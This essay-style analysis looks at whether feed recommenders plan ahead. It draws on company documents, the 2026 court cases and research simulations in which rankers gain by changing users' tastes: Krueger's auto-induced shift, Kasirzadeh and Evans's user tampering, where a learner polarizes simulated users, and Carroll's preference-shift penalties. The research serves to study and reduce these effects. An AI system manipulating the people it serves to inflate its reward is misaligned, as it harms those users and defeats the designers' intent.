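Generative recommenders produce a list of items much as a language model produces words. Kuaishou's OneRec, introduced in 2025, is a well-known example. As I recall from its first paper, the model generates a session of roughly 5 to 10 videos, a second model scores such lists by predicted user reactions, and training steers the generator toward high-scoring lists. Kuaishou reported a 1.6% increase in watch time.

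Training a system on a reward does not by itself make it optimize for long-term results. If the reward covers only reactions to one list, training pushes the system to arrange that list well, but not to give up engagement today for more next week.

### From predictor to planner

| System | What it aims at | How far ahead it looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn's profile model, 2026 | Fit between a post and a member's profile | Not at all |
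| Twitter and X, 2023–2026 | Weighted chances of reactions to a post | One post |
| OneRec, 2025 | Predicted reactions to a list | One list |
| YouTube's REINFORCE system, 2018 | Rewards following a recommendation | Hours |
| SlateQ, 2019 | Long-term engagement | Later steps, discounted |
| Facebook's notifications, 2018 | Activity and notification volume | Later steps, discounted |

The REINFORCE system is a borderline agent. Training favors choices that led to reward, but when a user opens YouTube, the policy may just repeat the kind of choice that worked before, as Shah suggested most such systems do. SlateQ estimates later value and picks the screen with the highest estimate, so it meets the definition of an agent, though a narrow one. Neither system searches through possible futures move by move, as a chess program does.

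### What a design leaves out

A design shows what one version of a system computes, but not why the company kept that version. X's weight on the "not interested" button is an example. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the public code by a private user, Mick, lists the weight's values since August 2026 as −43.2, −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. The first two changes increased its magnitude by exactly 10%, and the last by 5%. It looks like someone was adjusting the weight and watching the results, but the code does not record which results mattered.

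The reactions that a feed's model predicts also change over time. Narayanan noted in 2023 that Twitter did not appear to predict whether users would pause over a post, and he approved, because people stare at trashy content they would never share. X's 2026 model does predict whether users will pause. In October 2026 Elon Musk described further work on predicting viewing time and whether users read a post to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Each version of a model can predict only short-term reactions while the company revises it from one version to the next to pursue a long-run goal.

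Companies also choose which designs to publish, and a 2019 paper doesn't show what runs today. YouTube was at least still using rewards in 2026, when Google's agents rewrote part of a reward.

"Not designed as an agent" is therefore a fair description of Twitter's feed in 2023 and X's in 2026, provided the public code matches the real system. It is wrong for the parts of YouTube that used REINFORCE or SlateQ, and for Facebook's notifications from 2018. The premise would fail completely if major feeds planned over weeks or months, and none of the designs here clearly does this. But anyone who cites YouTube after 2018 as a pure example of unplanned side effects has to account for engineers having trained a recommender there to optimize for more than the next click.

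## Company documents and court records: YouTube and Facebook

Memos, announcements and testimony sometimes show why a company changed its feed and what its staff knew about the effects. They are most detailed about two changes in metrics, YouTube's in 2012 and Facebook's in 2018. They also help test the fourth premise of the precedent argument, that feeds had side effects nobody at the companies chose.

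### YouTube: from views to hours

Until 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggestions to maximize views. People decide whether to click before seeing any of the video, so uploaders could gain views with a misleading title or thumbnail. In a blog post that year, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube conceded that its system had favored videos that attracted clicks, such as those with thumbnails showing cleavage, over videos that kept people watching.

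Suppose YouTube can suggest either of two videos to 1,000 people. The first has a misleading thumbnail, so 100 people click, but they leave after half a minute on average. Only 40 click on the second, but they stay for an average of six minutes. The first video gets more views, 100 to 40, but the second gets more watch time, 240 minutes to 50.

In early 2012 YouTube began to rank videos for watch time instead of clicks. Clicks immediately fell by nearly 20%, partly because people stayed with each video longer, and some executives and video makers objected, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in ClickZ's *YouTube is "on pace to eclipse TV" thanks to savvy algorithm use*. Judged by clicks, the change was the kind of failure that experimentation software shuts down automatically. It survived because managers had decided to measure watch time, a decision they could not have made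 by A/B testing.

YouTube also wrote that it now favored videos that led to more viewing "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". So whatever its software computed in 2012, the company was already trying to lengthen whole sessions, six years before it described training a recommender on later rewards.

Months later, executives set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Optimistic forecasts at the time were for 400 million. YouTube reached the goal that year, and Goodrow announced it in *You know what's cool?* on behalf of the company's engineers. Daily viewing had grown more than sevenfold since 2012, when it was about 130 million hours (a little over 4 billion a month).

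This fits the third premise, that the selection worked, but it is weak evidence because the comparison is with a forecast rather than a control group. If each successful change raised watch time by 0.2%, YouTube would have needed about 460 of them to increase watch time from 400 million hours to a billion, and it might have launched that many. But more people also bought smartphones in those years, and the forecast may have been too low.

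Goodrow defended watch time as a better sign than views of whether someone enjoyed a video. That is plausible when the alternative is counting clicks on misleading pictures, but people can also spend hours on videos they later regret. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company said the metric favored outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube told Bergen and Shaw that in 2016 it had changed its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

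By 2019 YouTube had two more internal metrics. One was total time on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than hold people's attention. People familiar with the plans told Bergen and Shaw that these metrics also influenced search results, advertising and payments to creators, but that YouTube had not settled what counted as quality. Viewers' approval was not a reliable measure of it either, since a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy had more than 30 likes for every dislike on its latest videos. YouTube declined to comment on the new metrics and said it used many measures of success.

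The evidence is stronger for the thumbnail problem, which YouTube itself acknowledged. The claim that watch time favored offensive videos comes from critics, and neither Bergen and Shaw nor YouTube's posts cite a test that compared what people saw under the two metrics.

### Facebook: points for interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal he gave the company's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research finding that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

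In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz found from internal documents that the company had another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. In a training video, one employee mentioned both an "ethical duty" and the business risk that people would probably abandon an app that was bad for them.

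The new metric was called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. A like earned one point. A reaction (an emoji such as a heart or an angry face) earned five, as did a reshare without added text. A significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook made MSI a company goal and based the feed's value function on it, arranging posts to produce as many points as possible.

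The example below leaves out the multipliers and uses invented counts.

| Interaction | Points each | Wedding photograph: count → points | Quarrel about immigration: count → points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 1 | 200 → 200 | 20 → 20 |
| Reaction | 5 | 10 hearts → 50 | 30 angry faces → 150 |
| Plain reshare | 5 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 50 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 → 60 | 15 → 450 |
| **Total** | | **310** | **670** |

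The photograph drew 212 interactions and the quarrel 75, but the quarrel earned more than twice as many points. The live ranker used predictions of how each viewer would interact instead of final counts, but the weights had the same effect. Hostile comments also earned points. People who commented to complain about a post did not know that Facebook would treat their comments as a reason to show them more posts like it, according to an internal report from December 2019 described in CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*.

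Published accounts of the weights differ. According to CBS News, an ordinary comment earned 15 points, and only comments, messages and reshares with a photo, video or link earned 30. At 15 points per comment, the quarrel still scores higher, 445 to 280.

### What Facebook's staff found

Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had achieved much of what the company wanted. Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Staff also found that users considered posts from close connections more meaningful, and that these posts were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances.

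In repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. Ranking may not fully explain this, because Hagey and Horwitz do not mention a comparison group and 2018 was also the year of a scandal over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data. Staff also learned that publishers and political parties were making their posts more negative to suit the new formula. In November 2019 a researcher wrote that shares, angry reactions and laughing reactions were much more common on low-quality political news and on misinformation about politics and health.

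Facebook researchers also created three dummy accounts in 2019 and had each engage only with what the system recommended. Within days, the account of an invented American liberal was getting memes attacking a Republican senator. Recommendations led an invented conservative's account toward the QAnon conspiracy theory, and an Indian account's feed filled with violent images from the border with Pakistan. The exercise showed that recommendations could lead to such content, but three accounts that accept every suggestion can't establish how often this happens to real people. Facebook told CBS News that the conservative account was an example of research it did to improve its systems, and that this research had informed the decision to remove QAnon.

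### The downstream term and the proposed fix

Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. For example, a rumor might earn two points from Ana's own predicted reactions, and a cousin's photograph six, so the photograph would rank higher without the downstream term. If the model predicted that Ana's sharing the rumor would start arguments worth eight more points among people she doesn't know, the term would raise the rumor's score to ten and put it above the photograph.

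In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of reshared posts among people who were neither friends nor followers of the original author. In early tests, less false content spread when the downstream term was reduced for political and health information, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. It also made changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix to other content. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but set a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo is a subordinate's record of a meeting, written for colleagues, so it is good evidence of what the team understood but weaker evidence of Zuckerberg's exact words or reasons.

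In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits. He also said that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce such problems.

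### The angry reaction

A Facebook employee had asked whether giving reactions five times the weight of a like would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Washington Post reporting summarized by Nieman Lab (2021). Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction from 5 to 1.5, and then to zero in September 2020.

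When the angry reaction's weight was set to zero, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. Their activity on Facebook did not change, so the old weight had apparently not been increasing it. In the worked example, removing the angry points lowers the quarrel's total from 670 to 520. The quarrel still ranks well ahead of the photograph because most of its lead comes from comments, whose weight did not change.

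Facebook had also tried to push down individual posts that its software classified as bad, often by halving their scores. But a few posts scored as high as a billion, and halving a score that high still left the post with enough to reach the top of the feed.

Many of these documents came from Frances Haugen, a former employee who gave them to American regulators and whose lawyers gave redacted copies to Congress. They are good evidence of what staff measured, believed and proposed, but weaker evidence about causes. Many of the staff who wrote them worked on the teams that wanted changes, and the publishers and parties they quoted had reasons to blame Facebook for their own tone. The finding about the angry reaction is stronger evidence because Facebook changed one number and watched the result, although Nieman Lab's account doesn't give the size of the effect. None of this measures the 2018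 change's effect on a whole country's politics. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone said that ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing long before social media.

### The 2026 trials

The first jury verdict on whether social media design had harmed a young user came in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old whom the court called Kaley, said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram, which Meta (formerly Facebook) owns, at 11. She later developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. The jury had to decide whether the companies' conduct was a "substantial factor" in her troubles, a lower bar than being the main cause. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible, as Michigan Public's *Jury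 orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports.

American law protects platforms from most liability for what users post, so Kaley's lawyers challenged the platforms' design, including endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. Engineers added these features on purpose, and the verdict doesn't separate their effects from those of ranking. This makes the verdict poor evidence about what a ranker does when a company merely tunes it by metrics.

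The lawyers also showed the jury internal documents about attracting and keeping young users. According to one, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Zuckerberg testified that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. The companies argued that no scientific proof linked social media to mental illness, that Kaley's medical records described abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

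The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and repeated that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube had argued at trial that it is a streaming service, not social media. It followed with its own appeal on 13 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

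One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case concerned what Meta told the public about children's safety, including the danger from sexual predators, so the verdict is weak evidence about the aims of ranking. A judge's ruling in the second phase of the case, filed on 6 August, is more relevant. The judge found that Meta had deliberately designed its apps to prolong use, especially by teenagers, through autoplay, notifications, recommendations and endless feeds. The judge also found that these features contributed to depression, self-harm and other problems, and ordered Meta to pay $567 million for prevention and treatment, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Meta disagreed with the ruling and said it would appeal, as it had after the $375 million verdict.

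Instagram's top data scientist gave a different account of the company's aims at a Tennessee trial that August, saying the goal was to increase teenagers' "sessions", not their total time in the app. The data scientist admitted that total time had been rising too, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. Bing's experimenters had chosen sessions per user as a sign that people were finding what they wanted. But sessions per user would also rise if teenagers felt unable to stay away, so choosing sessions over minutes does not answer the charge of addictive design.

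The executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm told the Tennessee jury that protecting children also protects profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. Zuckerberg's question in Los Angeles relied on the same idea, that people leave a product that harms them. Facebook's long tests partly support this idea, since users without the quality terms eventually became less active. But the argument applies only to harms that drive people away, and the plaintiffs alleged compulsive use. A Meta safety executive told the same jury that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but had seen evidence only of "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*.

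Settlements then cut short three trials that might have tested these claims further. A federal trial in Oakland, California, began in August with claims by four of 29 states. Meta settled with the states for up to $17.1 billion and promised changes to Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the deal came before Zuckerberg's expected testimony. Tennessee's case also ended in a settlement that month, according to Hall's *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media lawsuit* (2026).

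A second Los Angeles trial never got past jury selection. Meta settled on 30 October, and Snap, the owner of Snapchat and the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial is expensive and embarrassing, so the size of a settlement is poor evidence of what the company's products did.

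*'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in October. That case was also about what the company told people, but the order was for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech.

### Did anyone choose the side effects?

The answer differs from one effect to the next.

| Effect | Did the company expect it? | Response |
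| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading thumbnails on YouTube | No sign that it did | Changed the metric in 2012 |
| Longer sessions on YouTube | Yes, this was the aim | Set a goal of a billion hours a day |
| Less time on Facebook after 2018 | Yes, Zuckerberg announced it | Accepted it |
| Angrier political posts on Facebook | Apparently not | Partial fix in 2020, with conditions on extending it |
| Toxic posts favored by the angry reaction | One employee raised the risk | Cut the weight in steps to zero by September 2020 |
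| Longer use by teenagers | Yes, according to the New Mexico judge | Meta disputes the ruling |

The thumbnails and the angrier political posts fit the premise best. The formula could favor angry politics without anyone wanting it to. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform had become too complex for it to understand how the change might backfire.

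But Facebook knew of the effect by April 2019, when limiting reshares was proposed, about 15 months after Zuckerberg's announcement. The company then took about another year to reduce the downstream term, and did so only for some content. During that year, it may still have been unsure of the effect's size or the right remedy. After the April 2020 meeting, leaving the rest of the term in place was a choice, because Zuckerberg had been presented with a specific fix and had said what would rule it out.

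Zuckerberg's condition also shows how a metric's side effects can persist even when people review every change. Fixes, like new features, were judged by their effect on MSI. Removing the angry reaction's weight did not reduce activity, so it could pass. A fix that made the feed calmer by reducing comments would count as a loss, even if users were better off. Selection by metrics, the second premise, therefore operated partly through executives who knew about the harm and weighed it against MSI.

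Higher engagement was an intended result, so it isn't a side effect. YouTube aimed to increase the hours people spent watching and succeeded, and Instagram's data scientist named more sessions as the goal. If the New Mexico judge is right, Meta also set out to keep teenagers on its apps for longer. The depression and self-harm that the judge linked to the apps' features could still be unintended. However, the companies deny that their products cause these harms, and a court ruling cannot replace an experiment that changes the feed and measures how people fare.

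## Models and simulations: when a ranker gains from changing its users

A feed can raise engagement by finding items that suit its users, or by changing its users until they respond more to the items it shows. A small example shows how a company could change people's tastes without anyone intending to.

Suppose a feed shows a user one item per round. The user clicks on item A with probability 0.5, and A has no lasting effect on the user. The user clicks on item B with probability 0.4 the first time and 0.7 every time after that, because B changes the user's taste.

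| Rounds | Expected clicks, always showing A | Expected clicks, always showing B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

A ranker that accurately predicts the next click always shows A. Suppose an engineer proposes, for some unrelated reason, to multiply the scores of items like B by 1.3. B's score rises from 0.4 to 0.52, so the new version shows B. In any test of two or more rounds, the new version gets more clicks, and the company launches it. The model still predicts only the next click, and nobody trained it to change its users.

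This works because testing software keeps each person in the same group on every visit, so the version that changed a user's taste is also credited with the later clicks. If the change takes k showings of B instead of one, B wins only in tests longer than 1.5 × k rounds. At one showing a day, B would win a two-week test if the change took nine days or less. Long tests reveal harm that drives people away, as Facebook's did, but they also give an advantage to versions that slowly change users' tastes in ways that keep them clicking.

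This does not mean B is a bad item. Opera and conspiracy theories can both be acquired tastes, and their click rates could look the same.

### A short-sighted learner inside an outer loop

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied how an outer loop can lead a learner to act on an incentive it would otherwise ignore. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner changes the data it will later receive, for instance by changing its users. The learner has an incentive to cause this shift whenever doing so would improve its measured performance. The incentive stays hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it, for example because training counts only immediate results.

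Their simplest test with rewards adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners to count only the current reward, so the intended behavior was to defect. Without an outer loop, the learners almost always defected.

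The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and software regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many learners then cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner's own training still counted only the current reward, but the replacement step favored learners whose earlier cooperation was paying off.

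A learner can also develop such behavior by accident, without an outer loop. Under specially chosen starting conditions, 10 of 30 learners trained with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, mostly cooperated. When a learner that repeats its moves cooperates, it has usually just cooperated, so it credits the current move with a reward that the previous one earned.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed with ten types of users and ten types of articles. They assumed that showing an article raises interest in similar ones, and that people return more often if they like the top article. A small neural network learned to predict clicks, and the outer loop kept the most accurate networks. With the loop, accuracy improved faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests shifted faster and further. Among networks that were right more than 60% of the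 time, those trained with the loop changed users more than equally accurate ones trained without it, so better prediction alone doesn't explain the extra change.

The outer loop in this simulation selected for accuracy and did not reward clicks. But accuracy also rises when users become easier to predict. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* argues that fast, emotional reactions vary less from person to person than considered judgments do. If so, selecting for accuracy could favor feeds that provoke such reactions.

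The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners among copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier actions. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop. In the news simulation, it made no clear difference to how much users changed. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable there because the copies diverged, so different behavior suited each one.

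The example of items A and B suggests another reason for such failures. Suppose the company randomly reassigns every user in each round, half to a version that shows A and half to one that shows B. In the second round, half of the users assigned to B have already seen it, so the group's average click rate is 0.55. Over ten rounds, the average clicks per user served in each round add up to about 6.4 for the B version and 5.0 for the A version. Swapping users removes the incentive to change them if the next learner shares in the benefit, as it does in the game, but here only a version that shows B benefits from a taste for B.

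### User tampering

Reinforcement learning can find the same opportunity without an outer loop because it trains directly on later rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. They describe a causal path in which a recommendation changes the user's opinions, which change later clicks, which bring reward. They call tampering "learnable" if a ranker can raise its expected reward through this path.

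Whether a ranker actually exploits tampering is a separate question, and changing users by accident doesn't count. Under their definition, a ranker exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendations would differ from those of the ranker that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a Q-learning program made 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trained on five simulated users. The strongly left-wing user, for example, clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Based on research into polarization, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing a post from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on posts from their own side. They capped the click rate at 75%.

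With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and switched to left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whom it could not polarize, it mostly recommended what the user already liked. The same phases appeared with simulated users that were not used in training.

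This can increase total clicks. Showing the strongly left-wing user eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.4 clicks. But if seeing them raises the user's click rate on left-wing posts to the cap, the last 15 recommendations bring in 11.25 clicks instead of 6.

A much simpler policy did about as well. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever had earned the most clicks on average. Yet the Q-learning program kept returning to tampering when it was retrained. Training can therefore settle on a harmful strategy even when a mostly harmless one would earn nearly the same reward. The simple policy did show some opposing posts by chance, so it may have gained a little from polarization too.

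One possible remedy is to reward the ranker according to a fixed model of what the user liked at the start. Changing the user then brings no extra reward. But if someone develops an interest in politics on their own, the feed will keep serving their old tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest dividing the ranker into parts that represent different groups. The part representing the user would not plan ahead, but parts representing others, such as content creators, could. They did not test this design.

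### Penalizing changes in taste

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for companies to estimate, before releasing a ranker, how it would change users' tastes. The method trains a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network infers each user's changing tastes from these choices, and can then simulate how the same users would respond to a different ranker.

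Carroll and colleagues judged the changes against two sets of tastes, those the user had at the start and those the user would have developed with a feed that chose items at random. They treated the second set as a rough stand-in for natural change. They then scored the recommended items by how engaging they would have been to a person with each set of tastes, and trained the penalized rankers on the sum of these two scores and ordinary engagement.

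| Ranker | Engagement, actual tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under a random feed | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-term | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The long-term ranker without a penalty got the most engagement by driving simulated users toward a single region of taste. By the users' initial standards, its recommendations had negative value. The short-sighted ranker also pushed users in that direction, though less strongly, so a ranker that does not plan ahead can still influence users.

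The penalty kept users much closer to both standards, but reduced the long-term ranker's engagement by about 30%. Companies in this industry celebrate gains of 0.2%, so few would accept such a loss voluntarily. The penalized rankers were trained on the sum, so their high sums are unsurprising.

A more encouraging result for practical use came from training rankers on simulated users. The neural network had learned to simulate these users from records, without access to the true rules of taste change. When tested on the "true" users, a long-term ranker trained this way scored 15.5 with the penalty and 3.4 without it. The method still depends on an assumption about how people choose among items, and it cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones. For example, it would penalize a feed for teaching someone to love opera if a random feed would not have done so.

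### When engagement misleads although tastes stay fixed

Engagement can diverge from users' interests even if users' tastes stay the same and the company wants only to please them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have wanted someone to take them away.

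Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a considered self. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which they call moreishness, and the user then goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to leave. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. While interested, it gets an average value v from each item, and every item costs W, the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere. For a user who opens the app,

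Expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Expected benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the time when the considered self is interested. The second covers the time when it wants to leave but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers the benefit. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.75, the results are:

| Moreishness p | Session length | Benefit to the user |
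| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 items | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 items | 7 |
| 0.8 | 8 items | 4 |
| 8/9 | 12 items | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 items | 0 |

At p = 0.9 the benefit of a visit would be −1, so the user stops opening the app. If a company keeps making its content more moreish, engagement rises steadily, peaks when a visit is worth nothing to the user, and then stops suddenly because the user quits.

Longer sessions can also be good for users. With no moreishness and q raised to 0.875, a session again lasts eight items, but the benefit is 16 instead of 4. A company can't distinguish these cases by session length alone.

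Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it must either be more moreish, or hold their interest for longer while giving less value per item. A long series of instructional videos is an example of the second case if one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing users' benefit. The model therefore doesn't justify rejecting engagement as a metric in every setting.

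As remedies, they suggest checking whether longer sessions leave people more satisfied, and comparing how long people want to stay with how long they actually stay. Reminders to take a break can also help, mainly where content is very moreish.

The model assumes that the considered self decides whether to open the app and correctly estimates the benefit, so on average nobody ends up worse off than by staying away. This assumption favors platforms because it leaves out people who open an app compulsively and regret it, as the plaintiffs in the 2026 trials alleged they did. The effects of Facebook removing its quality terms somewhat resemble the rise and collapse in the model. But users in the model quit as soon as a visit stops being worthwhile, whereas Facebook's decline took up to two years, so other causes may have contributed.

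### What the metric leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several things but can put only some of them into a metric. Its example is a feed whose total value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100.

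Suppose the metric counts only revenue and engagement quality, and the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. The amounts are invented.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Metric | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimization helps, because giving up a little diversity brings in a lot of revenue. After the midpoint, the loss in diversity outweighs the gain in revenue, yet the metric keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that pursuing any fixed, incomplete metric far enough will eventually make total utility arbitrarily low, provided that the trade-offs keep getting worse and the omitted attributes can fall far enough. In the example with items A and B, the user's taste is an omitted attribute, because a count of clicks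 doesn't measure it.

Even a metric that counts the real goal can fail if it also rewards a means to that goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can reach a goal worth a large reward M from a useful intermediate state, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the metric gives even a small reward to the intermediate state, the agent gets a higher average by staying there forever. In one case that average is M/20. In a feed, the intermediate state might be holding people's attention, which is a means of informing or entertaining them. The result assumes an agent that maximizes its average reward over a long period, so it applies less directly to a ranker that scores one post at a time.

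Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The optimizer can hold constant the attributes that the metric omits, or people can keep revising the metric to include whatever currently matters most. They prove that revising the metric steadily improves outcomes if the optimizer wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to keep up. Combining the two can reach the best possible outcome.

Companies already revise their metrics, as Bing and YouTube did. But the proof assumes that the people revising them know how much each attribute matters at that moment, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call community well-being "extremely challenging to measure". Automated testing may also violate the proof's speed condition, since it can change a feed much faster than people can notice what has been lost.

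### Users who steer the ranker

Users can also influence the ranker, for instance by not clicking on something they would enjoy. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead users must look for this to be worthwhile. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user has two selves. The considered self decides whether to engage with an item, but the impulsive self determines for how long.

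In the main case, the ranker can offer a tempting item, which keeps every user engaged for longer, or a rewarding item, which some users value more. It maximizes engagement and updates its estimate of a user's type after each response. If a user always accepts the tempting item, the ranker keeps offering it. Refusing the item gives the ranker evidence about the user's type, but the user gives up a small reward each time.

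When enough other people like the tempting item, the ranker offers it by default. Refusing it then pays only if the user looks ahead by more than

R ÷ (R − r)

steps, where R is the reward from the better item and r the reward from the tempting one. If R = 10 and r = 8, the user must look more than 5 steps ahead. If r = 9, it is more than 10, because refusing costs more now and gains less later. People who don't look that far ahead accept the tempting item every time, and the ranker continues to offer it.

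A small, deliberate signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes this easier. Suppose r = 8 again, the tempting item holds people twice as long as the better one, and the extra click reduces the reward by 1 unit. The required horizon then falls from 5 steps to 3.5. X's "not interested" button could work this way, as long as the ranker responds to it.

Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the ranker knows how each type of user behaves. Real users have to guess what a click will do, so they probably find it harder to steer recommendations than users in the model do. The result also means that companies may misread behavior, because a user may refuse an item to influence later recommendations, whatever they think of the item itself.

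### What would show that real rankers do this

In every simulation here where a ranker changes people's tastes, the researchers made that change possible by design. Krueger and colleagues say so explicitly. Carroll and colleagues made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a long-term ranker would act on its incentive to change tastes. These studies are good evidence that training and selection can find such an opportunity if it exists, but very weak evidence about how often it exists with real people.

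Direct evidence about deployed rankers is scarce. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The incentive to change users may also be weak in some systems that plan ahead. YouTube's 2018 recommender counted rewards over hours, which left little time to change someone's taste and gain from it.

Changes in what people choose don't prove exploitation. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose from songs by unknown artists, with the songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, and their popularity differed widely between identical setups. A simple popularity ranking can therefore reshape choices without planning or an outer loop.

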